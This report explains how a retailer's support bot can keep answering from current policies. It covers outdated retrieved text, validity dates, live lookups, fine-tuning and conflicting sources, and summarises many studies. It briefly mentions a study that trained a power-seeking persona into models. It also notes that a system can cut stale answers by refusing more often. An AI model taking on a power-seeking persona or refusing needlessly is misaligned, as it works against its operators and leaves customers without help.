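Without time weighting, the search returned outdated text about as often as current text. Time weighting removed much of the outdated text but also some of the current text, and half the searches still returned something outdated. When Ouyang and colleagues tried to improve semantic search by adding a reranker to vector search, it found more current passages but also more outdated ones.

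They also tested how models answer when given both the current and the outdated version. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 89% when it received the current passage and one irrelevant passage, but 73% when the second passage was an outdated version. The effect was larger with seven passages. Replacing one of the six irrelevant passages with an outdated one lowered the score from 88% to 64% and raised the share of wrong answers from 5% to 16%. This happened even though the prompt included today's date and the date each document was last changed, and told the model to prefer the most current information.

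The order of the passages mattered too, but its effect differed between models. With only the two versions in the context, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84% when the newer one came first and 61% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, scored 8% with the newer one first and 62% with it last. A retailer that sorts results by date therefore needs to test the order on the model it uses. Ouyang and colleagues list the close resemblance between their outdated and current texts as a limitation, but successive versions of a return policy also closely resemble each other.

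These models date from 2024, but newer ones can still give wrong answers when they are given an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed, including 70 on the policies of online platforms. They asked each model the same question without any documents and then with an outdated document in the context, and counted the correct answers that became wrong. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but adding one outdated document per question made 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong.

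Instructions to trust the documents made this worse. Without such an instruction, an outdated medical document overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The retailer needs an instruction of that kind, since its documents should override what the model learned in training. Its bot is also in a weaker position than the models in the experiment, because they had learned the correct answer, while a general-purpose model would not have learned in training that this retailer now allows 21 days.

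Removing old text before the search works much better than relying on the model to ignore it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports tests on facts about software, such as settings and version numbers, that had changed. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval, and 0% to 3% of the time when the software deleted the old value as the new one arrived. The model also gave fewer stale answers when it could decline to answer, but mostly because it declined. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that a system can reduce its stale answers by refusing more often and become less useful, so a retailer that counts stale answers should also count refusals.

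### Choosing the version that applies to an order

The retailer can't delete the 30-day rule on 1 March, because it still applies to customers who ordered in February. The retailer needs to keep both versions for a while and have a way to give each customer the right one.

A publication date on the document isn't enough. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their reversals and showed models the same old document twice, once with a date on which it still applied and once with a date after it had lapsed. The correct answer differed between the two, but models given only dates switched answers far less often than they should have. When the text stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the limit was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. So the retailer should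 write "applies to orders placed before 1 March" in the passage itself, because "last updated 1 March" would do little good.

The software can also choose which passage applies before sending anything to the model. The index stores **validity dates** with each passage, which are the first and last order dates it covers. The 30-day passage covers orders up to 28 February, and the 21-day passage covers orders from 1 March with no end date. The software looks up the order's date and discards every passage that doesn't cover it.

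A simpler filter would keep only the newest version. The table below shows what each filter returns on 28 March, when both customers ask whether they can still return their parcels.

| Filter | Ordered 27 February | Ordered 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 21 days (wrong) | 21 days (right) |
| Version in force on the day of the question | 21 days (wrong) | 21 days (right) |
| Version that applies to the order date | 30 days (right) | 21 days (right) |

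With either of the first two filters, the bot would tell the February customer that her time ran out on 24 March, when she has until 2 April. It would make this mistake consistently and with an up-to-date source, so nobody checking only for outdated answers would notice. Sorting by date has other faults. *When Old Facts Return* notes that putting the most recently added text first can push relevant passages down the list. Re-uploading last year's gift guide to fix a typo would also make it the newest document in the index.

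Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, work with rules of this kind, in which an amendment changes one clause and leaves the rest alone. One of their categories is the "legacy exception", such as a university's old graduation requirements for students who enrolled before 2021. Their system measures how far a version's validity period [*s*, *e*] is from the date *t* that the question concerns:

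Δ = 0 if *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *e*, and otherwise the smaller of |*t* − *s*| and |*t* − *e*|

For the February customer, *t* should be 27 February. The old version then has a distance of 0 days and the new one a distance of two, so the old one ranks first. If the software uses the date of her question instead, the new version has a distance of 0 days and the old one a distance of 28, and the bot gives the wrong answer. The formula works only with the right date, which "Can I still return these boots?" doesn't contain. The bot therefore has to look up the order before it searches the policies.

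Nam and colleagues combine this distance with the ordinary relevance score:

Score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × fit in time

Fit in time decreases as the distance grows, and α sets how much that fit counts. Questions that mention a specific date get a higher α. The test used 12,000 generated questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. The figures below are for keyword search. They range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right versions appear nearer the top of the first five results.

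| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.21 |
| Dates added to the search query | 0.15 |
| Filter based on effective dates, applied by rules | 0.17 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.28 |
| Filter with the correct dates supplied | 0.33 |

A filter given the correct dates did best, but the rule-based filter did worse than ignoring dates. Both discard documents, so the difference presumably comes from the quality of the dates. When the right document has the wrong date, a filter removes it, while TimelyRAG only ranks it lower. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with a reranker that favored recent documents. It cut errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when dates were accurate, did little without dates, and could favor outdated text when dates were wrong.

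The retailer has only 60 documents, so an employee can enter the dates by hand and a filter should work well. TimelyRAG makes more sense for a company with thousands of documents, where software has to extract the dates from the text. It added only two or three milliseconds per search. However, its test documents were synthetic, and it can't retrieve a version that the first search missed.

For a single change, it's simpler for the retailer to replace the old document with one that gives both return windows and their order dates, and let the model choose between them. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that large models can apply explicit limits of this kind. But a document that accumulates every past return window would become hard to read, and separate versions with a filter scale better. *VersionRAG* (2025) also records the sequence of versions and the changes between them, which helps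 with questions like "What changed on 1 March?" In a test on versioned documents, it answered 90% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

The retailer has to keep the old version in the index until the return window closes for the last February customer. If an order from 28 February arrives on 10 March, its 30 days end on 9 April. The retailer can then remove the 30-day passage from the index, but it should keep an archived copy elsewhere in case of a complaint. For a customer who hasn't ordered yet, the bot should filter by today's date. If she asks about returns in general and the bot doesn't know whether she has ordered, it can ask her or give both windows with their dates.

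### Looking up prices live

The bot can look up the delivery fee in the database that the retailer's checkout already uses, just as it looks up an order, so the fee doesn't need to be in a document. A request such as `get_delivery_fee(country="US")` returns 5.90.

Unlike document search, a lookup uses an exact key, such as a country, a product code or an order number, and returns the value stored for that key. It doesn't rank results by similarity, so the old fee can't outrank the new one. It also doesn't require anyone to split documents into passages or refresh an index. This removes the detection and indexing delays, so the update lag is the time someone takes to change the database, plus any delay from a cache in front of it. If the retailer schedules the change for midnight on 1 March, the checkout and the bot switch to the new fee at the same time.

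τ-bench, the customer-service test from the previous section, works this way, with the policy in the bot's prompt and, as Rabanser and colleagues describe, product catalogs, inventory, order histories and customer profiles in databases. The retailer might divide things up in the same way, with the rules in text and the values that apply to a particular product or customer in the database.

Lookups can go wrong in other ways. The model may choose the wrong product variant, or skip the lookup because the conversation already contains a price from an hour ago. A field called "price" may not make clear whether it includes tax. There can also be two correct values, today's price in the product table and what the customer paid in the order record. If a customer who ordered on 27 February asks why her delivery fee differs from the one on the website, the bot needs both figures. Each tool's name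 and description should make clear which one it returns.

The retailer should also take the figures out of its documents. If the help page on delivery still contains "$4.90", a search can return it alongside the $5.90 from the database, and the bot has to choose between two company sources. The page could instead say "The delivery fee appears at checkout", which stays correct when the fee changes.

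Part of the return policy can also move into code. A tool called `get_return_deadline(order_id)` could take the order date and the delivery date, apply the 30-day or 21-day window, and return "2 April" for the February customer and "24 March" for the other customer. The model then doesn't have to choose a policy version or count days. It still needs the document to explain the conditions, such as whether customers can return worn boots. Somebody has to update the code when the window changes, which may take longer than editing a page, but a programmer can test the result exactly.

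### Tests on searching a company's knowledge base

Most retrieval studies check answers to single questions. The banking test by Shi and colleagues is closer to real customer service, because the bot has to search during a conversation and then act on what it finds. The test has 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a charge. The bot starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so it can't carry out some procedures until it finds the page that describes them.

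Search alone isn't enough. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and then to raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so a bot that finds both policies will still fail if it handles the requests in the order she made them.

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of giving the documents to the bot.

| Access to the documents | Best score on a single attempt |
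|---|---|
| All 698 documents in the prompt | About 12% |
| Search | 25.5% |
| Only the documents needed for the task | 39.7% |

Without any documents, the average score was about 2%. Putting the entire knowledge base in the prompt was worse than searching it, even though everything the bot needed was there. The bank's task is harder than Eliav's, in which models found single facts almost perfectly in 64,000 tokens. The bank's library is about three times as long, and the bot has to combine many rules from it without being distracted by the rest. The last row matters most for the retailer because even with exactly the right documents, the best model failed three tasks in five, and better search can't fix those failures.

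The type of search made little difference. Averaged over all models, keyword search and two kinds of vector search each scored about 17%. Letting the model use commands to list, open and search the documents as computer files raised the average to 19%. It also made the typical reply 6.6 seconds slower, which customers would notice.

Newer models do considerably better. In an update, Shi and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, which could choose among all these kinds of search, completed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Part of the gain over GPT-5.5's score may come from differences in the setup. A retailer's bot should do much better on its simpler questions.

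How the bots failed matters more to the retailer than their scores. The largest group of failures that Shi and colleagues described, about 23%, involved inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many bots assumed that the customer meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts. In about another 4%, the bot took the customer's word for something it could have checked, such as whether the bank had approved her dispute. A retailer's bot makes the same mistake if it accepts "I ordered in February" without looking at the order.

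Stronger models also kept searching throughout the conversation, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on what they found. For example, a customer might ask about returning her boots and mention three messages later that a sole has come off. The rule on faulty goods may now apply instead of the return window, and the bot will only find it by searching again. GPT-5.5 needed about 9 searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise.

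## Fine-tuning the policy into the model

A fine-tuned bot can answer "21 days" without reading any policy, but the retailer has to train and test a new version each time the policy changes.

### From a policy to a trained model

An employee writes hundreds or thousands of short conversations with the correct replies, or checks ones that a language model has written. In one, the context includes today's date, 28 March, and the customer's order for boots, placed on 1 March and delivered on 3 March. She asks whether she can still return them, and the reply says that her 21 days ended on 24 March. In another, she ordered on 27 February, and the reply says that she has until 2 April. The retailer keeps some examples out of training to test the model on later.

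During training, software measures how much probability the model gives to each token of the correct text, given all the tokens before it. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss:

*L*(θ) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

*x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and θ is again the weights. Suppose a reply has reached "You can return them within" and the next token should be "21". If the model gives "21" a probability of 2%, this token adds 3.9 to the loss. At 90%, it adds only 0.1. The software calculates small changes to the weights that would lower the loss, applies them, and moves on to the next batch of examples.

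Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the tokens the model should produce. Continued pretraining computes it on every token of a text, so the retailer could train directly on the returns document without writing any conversations. The two methods give very different results in the experiments below.

A large model has billions of weights, and changing all of them takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized model. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights *W*, the new matrix is

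*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. These small matrices form an adapter, which the retailer can store as a separate file and load on top of the original model.

After training, the retailer tests the model on the examples it kept back and on questions unrelated to the change. Training on a narrow subject can damage abilities the model already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If the tests go well, the retailer switches its software to the new model and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

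If the retailer starts in early February and writes training examples for both sets of order dates, the new model can be ready before 1 March and the update lag is zero. But if the change is unplanned, because a carrier raises its prices at two days' notice or someone finds a mistake in the return rule at noon, the bot keeps giving the old answer while employees write examples, train the model and test it.

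### Why one number takes many examples

Many weights together make the model likely to give "30" as the return window, and they do so separately for each way of asking, so there is no single entry that training could overwrite. Training on an example with the question "How long do I have to return something?" raises the probability of "21" after that question and similar ones. It may do little for "Is three and a half weeks too late?" or for a question in Spanish about a gift.

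Training also shifts probabilities without deleting the old answer. Suppose last year's fine-tuning taught the model to say "30", and this year's reduces the probability of "30" to 5%. If the bot picks its words according to these probabilities, an employee who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the old answer. But if 1,000 customers a day ask about returns, about 50 will be told "30 days".

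Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, measured how much variety a model needs in its training text to learn new information. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model whose knowledge ended in 2022, on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, then asked it 468 questions about them. Training on the articles as written helped only modestly. Accuracy rose steadily as they added between 1 and 40 rewritten versions of each article. The styles ranged from very simple to terse and difficult, and included questions and answers.

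When trained on all four styles, the model did about as well as an untrained one that retrieved whole articles. When trained on plain paraphrases alone, it only approached the weaker result of a system that retrieved fragments. Abonizio and colleagues consider this inefficient because they think one or two versions of an article should be enough. However, Llama 2 could usefully rewrite its own training material, so a retailer wouldn't necessarily need a stronger model for that.

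Training on more rewrites also led to more forgetting. The average score on seven tests of general ability rose after a little training, then tended to fall as training increased. Retrieval lowered these scores more than most of the training methods did, but only because the researchers put an unrelated news article before every test question. A bot that searches only when necessary would mostly avoid this drop.

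The direction of a statement can matter too. Abonizio and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". A model that has learned "orders from 1 March have 21 days" may therefore have trouble answering "Which orders have 21 days?" The retailer should include both forms in the training data, along with examples of orders placed just before and after midnight on 1 March, late parcels, and customers who insist they have 30 days.

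### Fine-tuning and retrieval on new facts

In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues found retrieval more effective than continued pretraining. FineTuneBench, a 2024 test, found that models learned only a limited amount from fine-tuning on questions and answers. Both studies used models that are now old, and a later comparison gives a more mixed result.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. The questions were meant to require more than one piece of information, and each had four options, so guessing would score 25%. They tested three models that had finished training before 2024. For retrieval, the software found 20 passages, reranked them, and put the top four in the model's context.

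| Model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to follow instructions | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |

*Share of questions about 2024 events answered correctly, from Yang and colleagues.*

Supervised fine-tuning won clearly, but it had a large advantage. Two language models had each written questions about the same passages. Yang and colleagues trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so the fine-tuned models had already been trained on questions about the passages in the test. They also had an added component that could only choose among the four options, not write a reply to a customer. The models that used retrieval had no training for the task, only three worked examples in the prompt.

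Continued pretraining may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers split the articles into 1,000-token pieces, but their general settings cut every training sequence off at 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the models were trained on little more than a third of the text. But Abonizio and colleagues also found that training on documents as written teaches a model little, so the retailer shouldn't expect much from training on its new returns page alone.

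Both experiments taught the models facts they knew nothing about before. The retailer's task is probably harder if it trained last year's fee into the model, because the new fee has to replace the old one. Even in Yang and colleagues' test, retrieval more than doubled the accuracy of weak models without anyone writing a question for each fact. With retrieval, the retailer would need only a new document for the next change.

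### Training a whole policy document into the weights

A support policy consists mostly of rules that the bot has to apply, so tests on news are only a limited guide. The most thorough study of fine-tuning on such rules is *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Amazon and the University of Illinois, wanted to remove long policies from the prompt because they estimate that some real ones reach 50,000 tokens. The model would learn the policy in training and afterward receive only an identifier, such as "#P12301".

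They wrote a program, CC-Gen, that generates fictional policies together with databases, tools and customer requests. The policies are abstract. A typical rule might tell the bot to take the larger of 48 and some value in a customer's record and pass it to a tool. CC-Gen can vary one kind of difficulty at a time. A policy at task level 5 has five tasks, each requiring five correct values. A policy at workflow level 3 has conditions nested three deep, such as a retailer's rule that begins "if the item is faulty, then if the order is from 1 March, then if the customer has opened the box…"

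Nested conditions lowered completion rates for models that had the entire policy in the prompt. With five tasks, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, completed 82% of requests at one level of nesting and 53% at three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 75% to 6%. With 12 tasks and three levels, Qwen3-32B completed 11% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed none. The number of databases behind the tools had little effect.

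Liu and colleagues then trained two models to work without the policy text. For plain fine-tuning, they used 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples that showed each step of reasoning and each lookup. Plain fine-tuning needed a great many examples, and it did much worse on deeply nested rules. They therefore added a stage of continued pretraining before it, in which a language model sorts the policy's rules by type and writes different training material for each:

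- For facts, it writes paraphrases, and questions with answers.
- For rules of behavior, it writes about 1,000 model replies per rule.
- For conditional rules, it invents up to 5,000 cases per rule, with values from the database, and works out the right result in each.

A policy with five tasks of five values each can thus produce 125,000 simulated cases. The table shows the added stage's results with the largest set of worked examples.

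| Model | Levels of nesting | Policy in the prompt | Plain fine-tuning | With the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

*Share of requests completed at task level 5, after training on 30,000 worked examples, from Liu and colleagues.*

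Training greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B, which could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt. Qwen3-32B was much better at using the policy in the prompt, and training did not improve its performance here. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote some of the stronger model's existing ability. When they had Qwen3-32B generate the reasoning in its own training examples, instead of using reasoning they had constructed by hand, its score at three levels of nesting rose from 47% to 58%, slightly above the 53% for prompting.

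The added stage helped most when worked examples were scarce. With only 1,000 examples, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0% on three levels of nesting after plain fine-tuning and 36% with the added stage. All these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

The researchers also tried the method on τ-bench's retail tasks, modified so that the customer states the whole request at the start. Qwen3-32B completed 27.0% of them with the policy in the prompt, 23.5% after plain fine-tuning and 28.7% with the added stage. These percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, which would make the improvement over prompting two tasks.

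The retailer could handle effective dates by training the 30-day and 21-day policies under separate identifiers and having its software choose one by the order date. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on four policies at once, and it did about as well on each as when they trained it on that policy alone. But those four policies were quite different, and two versions that differ in a single number would be easier to confuse. The software would also have to look up the order date, so it could just as easily fetch the correct policy text.

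### When a new rule contradicts the trained one

Suppose the retailer trained its model on the 30-day window last year. On 1 March, instead of training again, it adds a line to the prompt saying the window is now 21 days. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of override. They gave the trained model its policy identifier, told it which parts of the policy had changed, and measured how many requests it completed under the changed rules. In a second test, they put a complete new policy in the prompt. In a third, they asked questions about the policy itself and had a language model grade the answers.

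| Test of Qwen3-32B | Untrained, policy in the prompt | Plain fine-tuning | With the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, unchanged | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Parts of the policy changed in the prompt | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Complete new policy in the prompt | 53% | 0% | 5% |
| Questions about the policy | 76 out of 100 | 0 out of 100 | 13 out of 100 |

*Results at task level 5 with three levels of nesting, after training on 30,000 worked examples, from Liu and colleagues. The paper gives the same 53% baseline for all three tests of completed requests.*

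After plain fine-tuning, the model failed every request under a changed rule, no matter how many examples it had trained on. The added stage raised the score to at most 25%, while a version that left out the simulated cases reached 27%. Liu and colleagues think that version was more flexible because it had memorized the policy less firmly.

Putting the complete new policy in the prompt didn't help either. No trained model completed more than 8% of requests that way, so a retailer that fine-tunes its bot can't count on pasting in the new policy until the next training run. The models could still follow instructions in general, since their scores on a standard instruction-following test didn't change.

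The last row of the table may be the most troubling for a customer-facing bot. The model learned to carry out the policy's tasks but could hardly say what the policy was. With the added stage, it scored 59 out of 100 on explaining the policy after 1,000 worked examples and 13 after 30,000, so more practice at the tasks made its explanations worse. Customers mostly ask what the rule is, and a bot trained on completed returns might process returns correctly but still misstate the return window.

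These tests are severe because the training included no examples in which the prompt changed a rule, and the rules were far more intricate than a return window. A retailer could include such examples, and Liu and colleagues expect that more of them would help. But the results show that a prompt edit can lose its effect on a fine-tuned model. A retailer that has trained a number into the weights has to test whether a line in the prompt still changes the answer.

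In other research, a different kind of training made overrides work much better. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the same two institutions, trained a small model that reads both text and pictures. Some of their policies were decision trees six levels deep, with conditions about what was in a picture. Others contained 24 rules on when to use each of 13 tools, and the right version of a tool could depend on who the user was.

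The TriMPI method has three stages. The model first trains on the policy text together with worked examples, then on worked examples without the policy. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A model that hasn't yet learned a complex policy rarely finds a right answer, so TriMPI generates half of the attempts with the policy in the context, then trains the model to produce the good ones without the policy.

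To test overrides, Wang and colleagues put changed conditions or tool rules in the context of the trained models.

| Policy | Untrained, changed rules | Plain fine-tuning, changed rules | TriMPI, changed rules | TriMPI, original rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree in text | 13% | 16% | 59% | 78% |
| Decision tree with pictures | 7% | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Tool rules | 19% | 39% | 59% | 76% |

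*Scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from Wang and colleagues. "Plain fine-tuning" used examples with reasoning. The last row averages the choice of tool and the details passed to it.*

In Liu and colleagues' test, TriMPI kept about three-quarters of its accuracy when the rules in the text policy changed, while Qwen3-32B kept about half. Much of the difference seems to come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and so depends less on imitating fixed examples. But the comparison with prompting overstates TriMPI's advantage, because the untrained 7B model could barely use these policies. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, scored 90% on the original text policy with no training, using only the policy in its prompt. On the tool rules it scored 56%, well below TriMPI.

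Fine-tuning and prompting can interfere with each other even when both use the same policy. When Wang and colleagues put the unchanged policy back into the context of a model they had trained to work without it, the model's score fell from 66% to 35% on the text decision tree and from 81% to 67% on the tool rules. Both scores were still well above the untrained model's. A retailer that trains a policy into the weights and also keeps it in the prompt as a backup therefore needs to test the two together.

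### Fifty changes in a row

A retailer changes its policies many times a year, so the model also needs to keep earlier updates when it learns new ones. *Cortex* tests this with 50 factual changes, one after another, on the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. For each change, the model receives a short text with the new fact, writes questions whose answers depend on that fact, and answers them with the text in its context. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights until the model gives nearly the same answers without the text.

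After all 50 changes, the better of the two versions retained 89% of the improvement from having the texts in the context, and 99.8% of its performance on other material. Older methods for editing facts in a model's weights did far worse. With four of them, 86% to 91% of replies got stuck in repetition or ran to the length limit after 50 edits.

However, the average combines very different scores for two types of question. The better version answered 95% of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but only 49% of questions that required a further inference from them. The other version, which used low-rank updates like LoRA's, scored 96% and 31%. The retailer's bot could therefore say "$5.90" when someone asks about the delivery fee but still add $4.90 when a customer wants the total for a $40 order.

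The model retained earlier facts only because training kept revisiting them. Training for each new change also included old questions, with fresh answers generated by the model. With this repetition, accuracy on the first 25 facts stayed above 96% after 25 further changes. Without it, accuracy fell to 41% in the better version and 8% in the low-rank one. The researchers had frozen the weights they added for the earlier facts, but adding new weights elsewhere in the model still disrupted the old answers.

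This kind of practice could cause trouble when a policy changes twice, because the fresh answers come from the model as it was just before the update. If the retailer raises its delivery fee from $5.90 to $6.40 and the training includes an old question about delivery, the model will be trained on "$5.90" again. This problem did not arise in the experiment because none of its 50 facts conflicted. The retailer would have to find every practice question that the new fee affects and either remove it or write a new answer.

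*Cortex* also tried to train general customer service advice into a model. On τ²-bench, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B completed 60.3% of tasks without the advice and 64.7% with it in the context. Two trained versions, tested without the advice in the context, completed 62.0% and 56.3%. The better one kept less than half of the small 4.4-point gain, and the other did worse than the model had before training.

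### What fine-tuning does well

Tone is easier to train into a model than facts are. *Cortex* trained two models to keep a persona without the instruction describing it. They retained 95% to 100% of the instruction's effect and wrote just as fluently. The persona was power-seeking, but a calm, brief one may well work the same way. When several facts were trained at once into three models, the models retained 80% to 91% of the gain. One likely reason for the difference is that every training example teaches tone, while only a few mention a given fact, such as a delivery fee. Tone also rarely changes, so the retailer wouldn't have to repeat the training often.

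Fine-tuning can also make prompts much shorter. On Liu and colleagues' generated policies, it removed up to 97.3% of the input tokens. Wang and colleagues report a reduction of up to 93.9%, which cut prompt-processing time by as much as 85.7%, so customers would see a reply begin sooner. But these figures compare fine-tuning with a prompt that contains the entire policy. On the τ-bench tasks, where the policy is short and much of the input is conversation and tool descriptions, the reduction was 34.8%.

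Retrieval also shortens prompts. Sending five passages instead of the whole library already cuts the policy text in each call by about 98%. Fine-tuning would remove only the remaining 1,250 tokens, and the retailer would no longer be able to change an answer by editing a document.

A more promising use of fine-tuning is to train the model to answer from whatever policy text it receives. Each training example contains a passage, a question and the answer that follows from the passage. The return window is 14 days in one example and 45 in the next. In a third, the passage doesn't mention returns, and the correct reply is to pass the customer to a person. Because the window varies, the model reduces its loss by using the passage rather than memorizing a number. The retailer can then change its window to 21 days without retraining the model.

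Keeta's developers already train their bot in much this way, but their published figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from better reading. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from tests of systems that turn each document into its own small adapter. When a customer asks a question, such a system would load the adapters for the best-matching documents, with or without the documents' text.

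Adapters alone didn't consistently beat ordinary retrieval, and they were much weaker on questions that required several passages. Adapters and text together did best, and followed the text more faithfully when it contradicted what the model already knew. Part of the gain may come from better reading skill, because each adapter trained on examples containing the document, a question and the answer. But these adapters also stored the documents' content, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Tang and colleagues rate updates as "easy" for ordinary retrieval and "hard" for any system with adapters, since a changed document needs a new adapter.

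An adapter usually works only with the exact model it was trained on, or a very close variant. If the retailer moves to a newer model, it has to train a new adapter even if none of its policies have changed. It would do well to store the training examples and tests separately, because it can reuse them with any model. Examples that teach tone or the use of documents will still be correct, but any that state a delivery fee will need checking before reuse.

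## When the bot's sources disagree

An update can leave the bot with two different answers to the same question. The table shows five ways this could happen at the retailer, each for a customer who orders on or after 1 March.

| Conflict | In the retailer's case | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text against the weights | The returns page gives 21 days, but the model learned 30 in last year's fine-tuning | 21 days |
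| One current document against another | The returns page gives 21 days and the gift guide gives 30 | 21 days |
| System prompt against a document | A forgotten line in the prompt gives $4.90, while the delivery page gives $5.90 | $5.90 |
| A correction against the old text beside it | The prompt still has the 30-day line, with an "UPDATE" further down | 21 days |
| A new rule against an earlier reply | The bot quoted $4.90 at 23:50 and the customer orders at 00:10 | $5.90, with an explanation |

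### Retrieved text against the weights

*ClashEval*, a 2024 test, gave models both correct and deliberately wrong documents. It measured how their choices varied with how far the document strayed from the truth and how confident the model was in its own answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, a language model wrote one passage supporting the correct answer and another supporting a plausible false one.

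The models then answered with one of the passages provided. One prompt instructed them to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. Another instructed them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1.

| Events | Prompt | Adopted the false answer | Correct with the true passage |
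|---|---|---|---|
| Before its training ended | Use your own judgment | 43% | 92% |
| Before its training ended | Check the passage | 75% | 63% |
| After its training ended | Use your own judgment | 92% | 87% |
| After its training ended | Check the passage | 91% | 78% |

The later events are the better guide for the retailer, because a general-purpose model hasn't learned the retailer's return window either. On those events, GPT-5.1 followed the passage about nine times in ten, whether the passage was true or false. So the model's weights will rarely stop the bot from following a new policy document, even if the document is wrong.

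Asking the model to check the passage made things worse. On the earlier events, nearly all the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost with a true passage became refusals to answer. A model has no independent way to check a shop's return window, so the retailer shouldn't ask it to. Lai and Huang warned the models about misleading text and told them to put their own knowledge first, which recovered most of the answers that false passages had displaced. A retailer would need the opposite instruction, because its documents should take precedence over what the model already knows. This is harder if the retailer has fine-tuned the model on the old rule, since new text may then fail to override the training.

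### One current document against another

When two documents disagree, the model's response should depend on why they disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions with real search results and had experts classify the conflicts. If the sources answer different parts of the question, the model should combine them. If they hold different opinions, it should report the debate. If one is out of date, it should give the newer answer, and if one is false, it should ignore that source. The retailer's two return windows apply to different order dates, so the model should combine them. The gift guide is out of date, so the model should give the newer policy.

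With an ordinary prompt, five models responded appropriately 59% to 68% of the time. When the researchers told them which type of conflict they faced, this rose to between 88% and 91%. But the improvement varied by type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 36% to 88% on conflicting opinions and only from 74% to 80% on outdated or false sources. A model told that one of its pages is out of date presumably still has to work out which one. When sources were outdated, models also often hedged by mentioning several possible answers. A business chatbot that did this might answer "21 or 30 days", which wouldn't tell the customer which policy is current.

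Several outdated documents can outweigh a single current one. After the change, the gift guide, an old blog post and a page of common questions might all still list 30 days. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, RAMDocs, that combines questions that have several valid answers with false and irrelevant documents. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every valid answer and no false one. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, did so for 33% of the questions when it read all the documents together.

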